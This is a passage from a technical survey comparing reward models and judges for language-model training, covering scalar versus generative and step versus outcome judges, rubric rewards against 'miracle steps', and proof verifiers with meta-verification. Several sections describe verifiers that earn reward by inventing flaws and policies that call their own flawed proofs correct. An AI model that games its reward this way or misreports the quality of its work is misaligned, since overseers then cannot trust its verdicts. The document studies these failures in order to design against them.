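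|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Scalar, pairwise | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| CLoud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

The scalar model beat DeepSeek-GRM by 7 points on questions with checkable answers and lost by 11 on RMB's everyday questions. Even with 32 votes and the meta reward model, DeepSeek-GRM stayed below the scalar model on the checkable questions. Its base model, Gemma, was not built to reason at length, and a judge that can't work out the answer gains little from writing out a check, even in mathematics and code, where doing so ought to help most.

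Whether a task is checkable doesn't fully explain whether scalar models or written evaluations do better. The scalar model also did better on PPE's human preferences, and the pairwise scalar model did slightly better than DeepSeek-GRM on RewardBench. Only RMB clearly favours the written evaluation. CLoud falls between the scalar model and DeepSeek-GRM on all four tests, though, so the differences probably come from how the judges work rather than from chance.

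The 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 built on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 91.8% in mathematics and 74.1% in code on RM-Bench, where the previous bests were 73% and 63%. It averaged 81.5 over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 78.8 for the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM, the best scalar model that Chen and colleagues tested. RM-R1's lead came entirely from RM-Bench, where it scored 83.9 and INF-ORM scored 70.9. INF-ORM was ahead on RewardBench, by 95.1 to 90.9, and slightly ahead on RMB.

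Those two models have different base models and training data. For a fairer test, Chen and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same pairs to output only the letter of the better answer. That version averaged 77.4, against 81.2 for the RM-R1 built on the same model. The gain from reasoning was 7.1 points on RMB, 3.7 on RM-Bench and only 0.5 on RewardBench.

RM-R1's advantage seems to come partly from reasoning while it judges, and not only from training on evaluations by the stronger models Claude and o3. The researchers trained another version to imitate those evaluations first and then to answer directly. It averaged 77.8, hardly better than the version that wasn't trained on them.

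### Scalar models with better data

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, showed how much a scalar model can gain from its training data alone. They collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public sources. Annotators carefully labelled a small set, using a search engine to look up facts and having code run. Language models then labelled more pairs, focusing on those similar to pairs the current reward model had got wrong. Their prompts included similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs. Reward models and language models then filtered the remaining millions without further human work, leaving 26 million pairs for training.

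The training used only the Bradley-Terry loss. The 8-billion-parameter version built on Qwen3 scored 75.1 on PPE's checkable questions and 81.2 on RMB. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 68.3 on the checkable questions, while DeepSeek-GRM, with 45 times as many parameters, scored 63.2 at best. On RM-Bench, the Qwen3 version scored 82.6, just below RM-R1's 83.9. However, the team reports that its best 8-billion-parameter model beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks it used, including RM-Bench.

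Groups of strong language models voted on many of the training labels, so some of the reasoning took place when the team built the dataset instead of each time the model judges an answer. This result therefore doesn't show that reasoning is unnecessary.

Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on the same base model, Qwen3-8B. Their judge, trained on 20,000 pairs, averaged 77.6 across three benchmarks when it answered directly and 84.2 when it reasoned first. Skywork's scalar model, trained on 1,300 times as many pairs, averaged 83.2. The Skywork model scored higher than the reasoning judge on RewardBench (93.7 against 91.9) and JudgeBench (73.4 against 72.4), but lower on RM-Bench (82.6 against 88.2).

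Reasoning therefore replaced an enormous amount of preference data, but it makes every judgment slower. Wu and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds for a direct verdict and 27 seconds for a reasoned one, about 230 times as long. Reasoning also wasn't always better. On RM-Bench, the team found that existing generative models did better than scalar models on hard pairs but worse on easy ones.

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) reports that scalar models fitted the training data more closely than generative ones but tended to overfit it and did worse on new kinds of data. To address this, it proposes a hybrid in which a language model writes out reasoning and a scalar model reads it before scoring. Training favours reasoning that helps the scalar model predict the labels. The hybrid matched or beat several much larger judges, of 27 to 70 billion parameters,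 on RM-Bench and PPE's checkable questions.

### Better rankings don't always make better rewards

All these figures measure how often a judge picks the better of a few answers. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same data and the same 3-billion-parameter Llama base. The generative model was clearly better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of that advantage disappeared when the team used each model as the reward for training a policy.

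Reasoning judges may give answers of different quality nearly the same reward because of how developers turn a comparison into a number. The judge compares each rollout with a reference answer, and the reward is the probability it assigns to preferring the rollout. Once the judge has written several paragraphs ending in favour of the rollout, that probability is close to 1. A rollout that barely beats the reference and an excellent one may both get 0.99, which leaves GRPO almost no difference in reward to learn from.

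Their alternative compares the rollouts with each other and rewards each for the number of comparisons it wins. Four explanations of the blood-pressure tablets might win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, which gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the verdicts are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the program keeps those with the widest voting margins and drops any that contradict them.

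With rewards built from rankings, the policy's score rose from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, and from 52.9% to 57.3% on MMLU-Redux, a set of knowledge questions. A remaining weakness is that four explanations of almost equal quality, if the judge ranks them consistently, get the same advantages as four that range from excellent to dangerous.

### Four kinds of judge under one protocol

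The other choice is whether to judge each step or the whole solution. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained scalar and generative versions of both outcome and process reward models, using the same base models and questions.

The training data for mathematics was PRM800K, which has human labels for individual steps. For other subjects, the data came from MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option questions in 14 domains, including law, health, history and engineering. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 training questions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which was given the correct option, marked the first bad step in each solution.

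The scalar process model scored every step and used the lowest step score as the solution's score. The team trained both generative models on verification chains written by QwQ-32B, keeping only the chains whose verdicts matched the labels. The outcome version ended its chain with one yes or no, while the process version worked like ThinkPRM and stopped at the first bad step. At test time, each generative model checked a solution 10 times (16 in mathematics), and the team averaged its probabilities of "Yes".

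The mathematics results agreed with earlier work. Of the two scalar models, the one that judged steps did better overall. The generative models were better than both scalar models at choosing among 16 solutions, and the outcome version did slightly better than the process version.

Step checking lost its advantage outside mathematics. The table shows each policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro when judges with 14 billion parameters pick the best of 16 solutions.

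| Policy that wrote the solutions | Majority vote | Scalar outcome | Scalar process | Generative outcome | Generative process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

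The generative outcome model scored highest in every row, by 2 to 5 points. It averaged 69.2 over the five policies, while the generative process model averaged 65.5, about the same as the two scalar models. Lee and colleagues call the generative process model "not competitive", which is too strong because it is true only in comparison with the generative outcome model. Still, matching the scalar models is a weak result for a judge that writes out ten checks per solution.

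The pattern held with two other base models. The team also tested the judges, without retraining, on GPQA's science questions and on medical and legal exams. The generative outcome model did best on GPQA. On the two exams, both generative models did much better than the scalar ones, and the outcome version did better than the process version or about as well.

Generative models also needed less data. When the team trained a separate judge for each domain, the scalar models got much worse, while the generative ones got only slightly worse and sometimes improved.

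### Why step checking lost

A step-by-step judge's small errors add up over a long solution. Suppose a judge correctly passes a sound step 98% of the time, and rejects a solution if it rejects any step. If its errors are independent, it passes a sound 5-step solution with probability $0.98^5$, or about 90%. That falls to 82% for 10 steps and 67% for 20. A judge of whole solutions that passes 90% of sound ones, whatever their length, would pass about as many sound 5-step solutions and many more sound 20-step ones.

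Lee and colleagues put this into theorems. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the logarithm of the judge's score and the logarithm of the true probability that the solution is right. For a solution with $T$ steps, they prove

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{process}}^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{outcome}}^2] \le \tau^2 + \beta^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is a lower bound on the average variance of the judge's error on a step. Errors on steps up to $k$ apart may partly cancel, and $\rho$ limits how much. On the right, $\tau^2$ and $\beta^2$ cover the outcome model's variance and bias. If $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, $k = 1$ and $\rho = 0.002$, the process model's mean squared error is at least 0.03 for 5 steps and 0.12 for 20. Taking square roots shows that its score is typically off by a factor of at least 1.19 for the shorter solution and 1.41 for the longer. A generative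 process model has a higher minimum error because sampling its written checks adds noise at every step.

The theorems prove less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues assume that an outcome model's variance doesn't grow with length, although longer solutions may well be harder for it to judge too. They also assume that a right final answer means every earlier step was right. Finally, they analyse a process model that multiplies its step scores, but their experiments used the lowest step score.

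The experiments give better support. As solutions got longer, both process models became much less accurate than the outcome models at telling right answers from wrong ones. In domains with longer solutions, the generative process model's gain over a majority vote tended to be smaller (a correlation of −0.61), while the two outcome models' gains tended to be larger (+0.32 and +0.40). Even with only 14 domains, the first correlation is unlikely to be chance, but the other two could be.

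Another reason is that policies sometimes make a mistake and recover. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. The process models were especially bad at recognising these answers as right, and got worse as they grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, while the outcome models improved. Larger process models may have better learned the rule they were trained on, which treats everything after a mistake as wrong.

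To test whether the outcome models had just memorised the answers, Lee and colleagues replaced the steps before the last one with steps from other solutions. The models' accuracy fell sharply, so they had been using the earlier steps.

Noisy labels matter too, though it's hard to say how much. Deliberately flipping some of PRM800K's step labels made the scalar process model much worse but had little effect on the generative one. The model that labeled the MMLU-Pro steps was also told to mark a step bad if checking it would take a lot of effort, which mixes up correctness with clarity. But replacing about 60% of those labels with labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the scalar process model's best-of-16 accuracy by only 1 point and the generative one's by 0.6. Either the new labels were noisy as well, or noise was not the main problem.

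The last explanation is the filter on the training data. It kept a verification chain for the generative process model only if every verdict, up to the first bad step, matched its label. If each verdict matches 90% of the time, 59% of 5-step chains pass but only 21% of 15-step chains do. The filter kept 28% of the process chains overall and 13.5% in engineering, compared with 51% of the outcome chains. The process model therefore trained mostly on short solutions but had to judge long ones.

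Lee and colleagues measured the length mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which here is roughly the average number of steps by which training solutions would have to change in length to match those in the test. The distance was 0.5 for the generative outcome model and 3.1 for the generative process model. Relaxing the filter cut the process model's distance to 2.0, but its best-of-16 accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. The filter may well have lowered accuracy, but it explains little of the six-point gap unless most of the harm comes from the mismatch that remains.

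Fan and colleagues avoid both the noisy labels and the filter by rewarding only TIPS's final verdict. Lee and colleagues left out judges trained by reinforcement learning, which they describe as uncommon. This is a large omission, since DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and TIPS were all trained that way. Lee and colleagues' results show that step checking is a poor choice when a judge learns by imitating chains filtered against machine-made labels, but a judge trained by reinforcement learning might do better.

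### What Lee and colleagues recommend

On MMLU-Pro, both scalar models took 0.0005 seconds per solution. The generative outcome model took 0.0571 seconds for its ten checks, 114 times as long, and the generative process model 0.0306. The process model was faster because it stopped at the first bad step, which is also how it misses recoveries. The recommendations follow from these times and the accuracy results:

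| Situation | Recommended judge |
|---|---|
| Short solutions, clean step labels and little time | Scalar process |
| Long solutions or frequent recoveries | Generative outcome, or scalar outcome if computation is short |
| Mixed or changing subjects | Generative outcome |
| Noisy labels | Either outcome model |
| A strict limit on computation or waiting time | Either scalar model |
| Little training data | Either generative model |

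For medicine and law, where reliability matters most, they recommend the generative outcome model. This is reasonable if reliability means picking the right option. But every test in the comparison counts a solution as good if its final answer is right. The outcome models were trained to predict this in every field except mathematics, where they were trained to predict whether every step was correct. When a process model rejects a solution because of a wrong step, the test counts the rejection as an error if the final answer is right.

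Not all of those cases are recoveries, because Lee and colleagues count any solution with a wrong step and a right answer, whether the policy noticed its mistake or got lucky. With ten options, a random guess is right a tenth of the time.

### Right answers from invalid steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat solutions that reach a correct answer through unsound reasoning as failures. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy by rewarding only its final answers, then looked for such solutions in its output.

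In one problem, the task is to find every pair of functions, $f$ and $g$, that satisfies a certain equation for all positive whole numbers. The policy tries two pairs, and both fail. It then tries $f(n)=n$ and $g(n)=1$, which is the right answer, though nothing in its working suggests this pair. It checks the pair only for $n=1$ and concludes that it works. In arguing that no other pair works, it confuses applying $f$ twice with squaring $n$. Checking only the final answer against an answer key gives this solution full marks.

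The researchers call the sudden appearance of the right result a miracle step. Four annotators sorted the failures they found into six types:

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored conditions | Dividing by $x$ without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing 1, 2 and 3, then concluding "for all $n$" | 21 |
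| Miracle step | Writing $x=1003$ after confused working | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Taking a triangle to be equilateral, which happens to be the right case | 18 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Finding $x=-5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x\rvert$ | 15 |

Cancelling the sixes is nonsense, and a more serious failure than forgetting to rule out zero, which a teacher might let pass.

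Mang and colleagues suspected that miracle steps come from memory. They made the policy answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. For problems where it had produced a miracle step, these included the right answer 83% of the time, compared with 63% for the other types. This is consistent with the answers having appeared in the policy's early training data, but the researchers acknowledge that it is only a correlation.

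Larger models also reached right answers through unsound reasoning. On 32 problems where all the small policy's right answers had relied on unsound reasoning, so did 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Both models date from 2025, and the problems were chosen because they invite such errors, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use today.

To discourage these failures, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem. A rubric might require the solution to check the conditions for a calculation, or to justify a general claim instead of testing examples. Gemini then scored sample solutions from 0 to 10, and a 4-billion-parameter judge learned to write an analysis and predict the score. This judge detected unsound solutions with an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a model that had only the list of failure types and 0.38 for an existing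 7-billion-parameter process model. However, 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were unsound.

The team then trained the policy again with the judge's score as the reward instead of the answer check. The results were clearest on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. Each policy made 1,024 attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt reached the right answer with reasoning that Gemini judged sound. The share solved rose from 26.7% with the answer-only reward to 62.6% with the rubric reward. Across the tests, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and ignored conditions from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the policy now wrote out more steps and so had more chances to make mistakes.

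The result is weaker because Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the judge, and decided which final solutions were sound. The researchers checked those decisions against human experts and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90) and no bias towards the rubric-trained policy. But they didn't test Gemini's scores without rubrics, so they can't say how much the rubrics contributed.

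*PRIME* (2026) reports a similar benefit with a different judge, an open model with 120 billion parameters that checked either the final answer alone or both the answer and the reasoning behind it. Checking both raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7%, and a 14-billion-parameter policy's from 43.2% to 47.1%. On AIME 2024, each policy gained more than 8 points. The policies' better reasoning seems to have also led to more correct answers.

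Mang and colleagues describe their rubric reward as process-oriented, and it does assess the reasoning process. But the judge was trained on scores for whole solutions and gives each solution a single score, so it is a generative outcome model, the kind that did best in Lee and colleagues' comparison. Its training labels record whether the reasoning was sound, whereas those in the MMLU-Pro tests record whether the answer was right. The two studies are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Neither gives much reason to want a separate verdict on every step, but Mang and colleagues give a strong reason not to train a judge on final answers alone.

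### Rewarding steps in a very small model

Separate step rewards helped in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), where a program checked the steps instead of a model. The researchers trained a Qwen policy with only half a billion parameters on GSM8K. The program compared each calculation in an attempt with those in the reference solution. The step reward was the share that matched, with a penalty if the attempt had more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. The researchers combined this with a reward for the final answer, giving the steps a weight of $\lambda$ and the answer $1-\lambda$. An attempt with three of four steps right and a wrong answer earns 0.75 if $\lambda = 1$, and nothing if $\lambda = 0$. The researchers measured accuracy on all 1,319 test questions and the share of valid reasoning on a sample of 45.

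| Weight on steps ($\lambda$) | Accuracy (%) | Valid reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 61.1 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 57.4 | Not reported |
| 0.1 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| 0 | 53.8 | 40 |

Rewarding only the steps gave the best accuracy, 10 points above rewarding only the answer. Step rewards probably help because they give partial credit. Even when every attempt at a problem fails, some get more steps right than others.

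In the researchers' results, the step reward alone produced fewer valid solutions than the answer reward alone (about 10 of the 45 sampled, against 18), although the abstract says that rewarding steps made the reasoning more valid. The step-trained policy wrote long solutions that repeated steps and contradicted themselves. Each matching calculation earned credit whether or not the argument made sense. Giving the answer a tenth of the weight lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and raised the number of valid solutions to 27, though a sample of 45 is too small for precise comparisons.

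This also tests step rewards under ideal conditions, because the program had a reference solution to compare with and the policy was never exposed to a judge's mistakes. A learned judge would have to produce the step verdicts itself, and Lee and colleagues' results show how badly wrong those verdicts can be.

### Where there is no answer key

Almost all the evidence on step-by-step checks comes from questions with a known answer, because researchers need the answer to label solutions, filter verification chains and measure results. This evidence is therefore only a proxy for performance on tasks that no program can grade.

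The closest substitutes are the benchmarks built on preferences, but their results conflict. On RMB, written reasoning helped in both comparisons that used the same data, by 11 points for DeepSeek-GRM and 7 for RM-R1. On PPE's human preferences, DeepSeek's scalar model beat its reasoning judge by almost 4 points. Both benchmarks also record which answer somebody preferred, not necessarily the better one.

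Medical exam questions are also a weak substitute. A judge may reliably pick the right drug for high blood pressure from a list and still approve an explanation that never warns the patient what will happen if she stops taking the drug.

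## Judging mathematical proofs written in ordinary language

A mathematical proof written in ordinary language may have no final answer to compare with a key, and no program can check the text as it stands. But mathematicians can usually tell whether a proof holds, and whether a reasoning judge found its real flaw. Proofs are therefore the best available test of how far developers can trust such a judge when there is no automatic checker.

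Experts don't agree perfectly either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad on the usual 0–7 scale. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%.

### A verifier that lists the flaws

At DeepSeek, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that reads a problem and a proof without seeing a reference solution. It writes an evaluation that covers the key steps and lists any flaws, then gives one of three scores:

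- 1 for a complete proof with every step justified
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or leaves out details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

A proof that relies on a published result without proving it can't score 1. The verifier gives one verdict on the whole proof, so it is a generative outcome model.

For training data, the team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them several times, and mathematical experts scored a random sample on the same three-level scale. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning with GRPO. If the experts' score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the reward is

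$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has both an evaluation and a readable score, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 1 to a proof the experts scored 0.5 earns 0.5. If the experts scored the proof 0, it earns nothing.

A verifier can earn this reward in full without finding the real error in a proof. Suppose a proof divides by $x$ in its fourth line without checking that $x$ isn't zero, and the experts gave it 0. One evaluation points out the division, while another wrongly claims that the algebra in the second line is mistaken. Both give the proof 0, so both earn the full reward. With only three possible scores, a verifier may often guess that a proof is weak without finding the error, and this reward then encourages it to invent one.

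The policy later uses the list of flaws to revise its proofs, so an invented flaw may lead it to rewrite a correct step and leave the real error in place.

### Checking the reported flaws

Shao and colleagues' remedy is meta-verification, in which a second model checks the first one's evaluation. Experts read a set of evaluations and scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. The team trained a meta-verifier to predict these expert scores, then multiplied its score into the verifier's reward:

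$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

If the meta-verifier gives a 0 to the evaluation with the invented algebra mistake, that evaluation now gets no reward, even though it scored the proof correctly. The meta reward model that filtered DeepSeek-GRM's votes was trained only on whether verdicts were correct, whereas the meta-verifier was trained on experts' opinions of the evaluation itself.

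On held-out proofs, the average quality of the evaluations, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier also supplied the reward, so part of the gain may only mean that the verifier learned to write evaluations that the meta-verifier scores highly.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a more independent test in *AdvancedMathBench*. Experts with doctoral-level training marked both fatal errors and minor slips in AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, since the first mistake in a proof is often not the fatal one. The team then trained a 35-billion-parameter judge with two different rewards. The version rewarded only for its verdict rejected 67.3% of flawed proofs. The version also rewarded for how well its reasons matched the experts' analysis rejected 72.1%, and it accepted about as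 many sound proofs as the first. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is at most four or five proofs.

Large general models, prompted as judges, also give right verdicts for wrong reasons. Kong and colleagues tested several on 888 proofs:

| Judge | Sound proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Flawed proofs rejected for reasons that match the experts' (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
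| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its reasons didn't match the experts'. The researchers had picked proofs on which a judge model's verdict changed between runs, so these rates are worse than they would be on ordinary proofs. Newer models may also do better.

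Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, because the claim points to a particular place in the proof. The same would be true of some criticisms of the blood-pressure explanation. If a judge objects that the explanation never mentions side effects, a second model can check by reading it, but the second model is no better placed than the first to decide whether the explanation is too technical for this patient. Meta-verification also does little about flaws that the verifier never reported.

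### A reward for admitting errors

Shao and colleagues next used the verifier as the reward model for a policy that writes proofs. They noticed that when the policy wrote a proof and assessed it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. If the verifier gives the proof a score of $s$, the policy gives its own proof $s'$, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verification score of the self-assessment, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

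$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

The table gives the highest reward possible in five cases.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's score for its own proof | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that fails to prove the theorem still earns some reward if it accurately explains what is wrong with its proof. It earns far more by fixing the error, and this encourages it to look for flaws before it finishes.

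The incentive depends on the verifier being right. If the verifier misses a fatal error and gives the proof a 1, a policy that calls the proof perfect can earn the full reward, while one that scores the proof 0 because of the error earns 0.76.

Self-assessment also lets the policy revise its work. On shortlisted problems for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the team repeatedly gave the policy its previous proof and self-assessment until it scored its own proof 1 or had made eight attempts. The average score rose with the number of attempts allowed. When the policy used its own scores to pick the best of 32 final proofs, the chosen proofs were clearly better than average. The team's own verifier scored the proofs, so this mainly shows that the policy had learned to judge proofs as the verifier does.

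### Labelling harder proofs without experts

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler, and experts needed longer to find them. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling:

1. The verifier evaluates each proof many times.
2. For every evaluation that reports a flaw, the model runs several meta-verifications. The evaluation counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough valid evaluations share the lowest score given to the proof, that score becomes the label.
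4. If no evaluation reports a flaw that holds up, the label is 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

Suppose the verifier evaluates a proof eight times, three evaluations give it 0, and meta-verification confirms that two of the three are valid. If the rule requires two valid evaluations, the label is 0. If it requires three, the proof is either sent to an expert or discarded.

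Repeating the check helps because only a few of the checks have to find a subtle flaw. If each check has an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, 64 checks find it at least once 99.9% of the time. With a 1% chance, they find it 47% of the time. If the verifier can't recognise that kind of error at all, more checks won't help. The proof then gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept the error.

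In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figure for the agreement. *ProofVerifier* (2026) addresses the same shortage of labels more cautiously, by combining agreement among several models with human audits.

### Gold medals in 2025 and 2026

For the hardest problems, the DeepSeek team used one model both to write proofs and to check them. It began with 64 proofs of a problem and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks. In each later round, the team kept the 64 proofs with the best average scores and paired each with eight of its checks, favouring those that reported flaws. The model wrote a revised proof from each pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. If every new proof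 gets 64 checks, a problem that runs for all 16 rounds needs more than half a million.

Experts graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and four of the six from the 2024 Chinese olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90.

The model's proofs passed all 64 checks on the problems it fully solved. On the others, the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. This is good evidence for the verifier, because the experts graded the proofs independently of it. But the evidence covers only 24 competition problems and doesn't show how often a flawed proof would pass all 64 checks elsewhere.

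Those results date from November 2025, and AI has since done much better on competition problems. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored a perfect 42 at the IMO, up from a best AI score of 35 the year before, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Huawei also reported full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

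Gold-medal scores have also become cheap. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, a test by the AI coding tool company Cline, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one above the gold cutoff.

### When one error is enough

Pessimistic verification accepts a proof only if it passes every check. This suits proofs because a single fatal error makes a proof invalid, no matter how many checks miss it.

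Suppose each check finds the error in a flawed proof with probability $d$ and wrongly rejects a sound proof with probability $f$. If $n$ checks are independent,

$$P(\text{flawed proof accepted}) = (1-d)^n, \qquad P(\text{sound proof rejected}) = 1-(1-f)^n$$

With $d = 0.4$, the results are as follows:

| Checks | Flawed proof accepted (%) | Sound proof rejected, $f=0.02$ (%) | Sound proof rejected, $f=0.1$ (%) |
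|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 13 | 8 | 34 |
| 8 | 2 | 15 | 57 |
| 16 | Under 0.1 | 28 | 81 |

Majority voting makes the verdicts worse here, because most checks miss the error. With nine checks, at least one finds it 99% of the time. But the pessimistic rule, which rejects a proof if any check finds a flaw, works only if the judge rarely reports flaws that aren't there. A judge that wrongly rejects 10% of sound proofs in a single check will reject more than half of them over eight checks. Meta-verification therefore helps here too, because it discourages such false reports.

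In practice, repeated checks are far from independent. In a single pass, Kong and colleagues' final judge rejected 77.0% of flawed proofs and accepted 81.4% of sound ones. With eight independent passes, the pessimistic rule would have rejected almost every flawed proof and accepted only 19% of the sound ones. It actually rejected 85.0% of flawed proofs and accepted 79.4% of sound ones. The judge evidently repeats most of its mistakes, of both kinds, in every pass, so the rule catches fewer flawed proofs than it would if the passes were independent, but also rejects far fewer sound ones.

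Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, made the checks less alike by having the judge look at different parts of the proof. Their progressive method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Three rounds take at most seven checks. Obvious errors take only one check to find, and only proofs that pass the earlier rounds are read more closely.

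In a test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 1,000 olympiad proofs that people had graded, the progressive method rejected 82% of flawed proofs, compared with about 66% for one ordinary check. However, it also accepted fewer of the sound proofs, 85% instead of 92%. In a separate comparison on part of the same data, majority voting hardly changed the results.

Some of the rejections that looked false were correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had given full marks and GPT-5 had rejected. In nine, GPT-5 had found a serious error that the graders had missed. Nine more involved minor errors, and only two of GPT-5's objections were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The samples are small and the researchers did the review themselves, but the difference between the two models is large enough to be believable.

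Kong and colleagues found almost the opposite for GPT-5.5. It rejected 95 sound proofs, and they attributed 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness, such as objecting to a conventional omission or a choice of notation. Part of the disagreement is about how much detail a proof needs. In their tests, models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject a larger share of flawed proofs (rank correlation 0.78 across eleven models), but writing ability was only weakly related to overall accuracy as a judge (0.21).

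The progressive method also helped with solving problems. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of 42 on IMO 2025 when it answered without checking and revising its proofs. Revising after checks raised its score to 17 with twelve repeated checks of the whole proof and to 22 with the progressive method, which used a quarter fewer tokens. On one problem, both methods lowered its score from 6 to 4. IMO 2025 had only six problems, which is too few to measure the gain precisely.

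Even a good judge can accept more flawed proofs than sound ones if most of the proofs it grades are flawed. For example, if a judge accepts 79.4% of sound proofs and 15% of flawed ones, and half of the proofs it grades are sound, then 84% of those it accepts are sound. If only a tenth of the graded proofs are sound, which is more realistic when a policy attempts a very hard problem, that share drops to 37%.

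### Where judges and experts still disagree

Ospanov and colleagues tested how well general models grade proofs by taking correct solutions and adding errors that should lower the grade by a certain number of points. They measured agreement with a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and that counts large disagreements more heavily. Two experts reached 0.76. No general model reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and without them the best reached 0.53.

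Extra computation helped some models. In one method, the model argues for each possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judges which argument is fairest. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.46 with the best majority vote to 0.63, but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 0.66. The method also needs a reference solution, which open problems don't have. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that a judge doesn't need to be a strong model if it has a reference solution and only has to pass or fail a proof.

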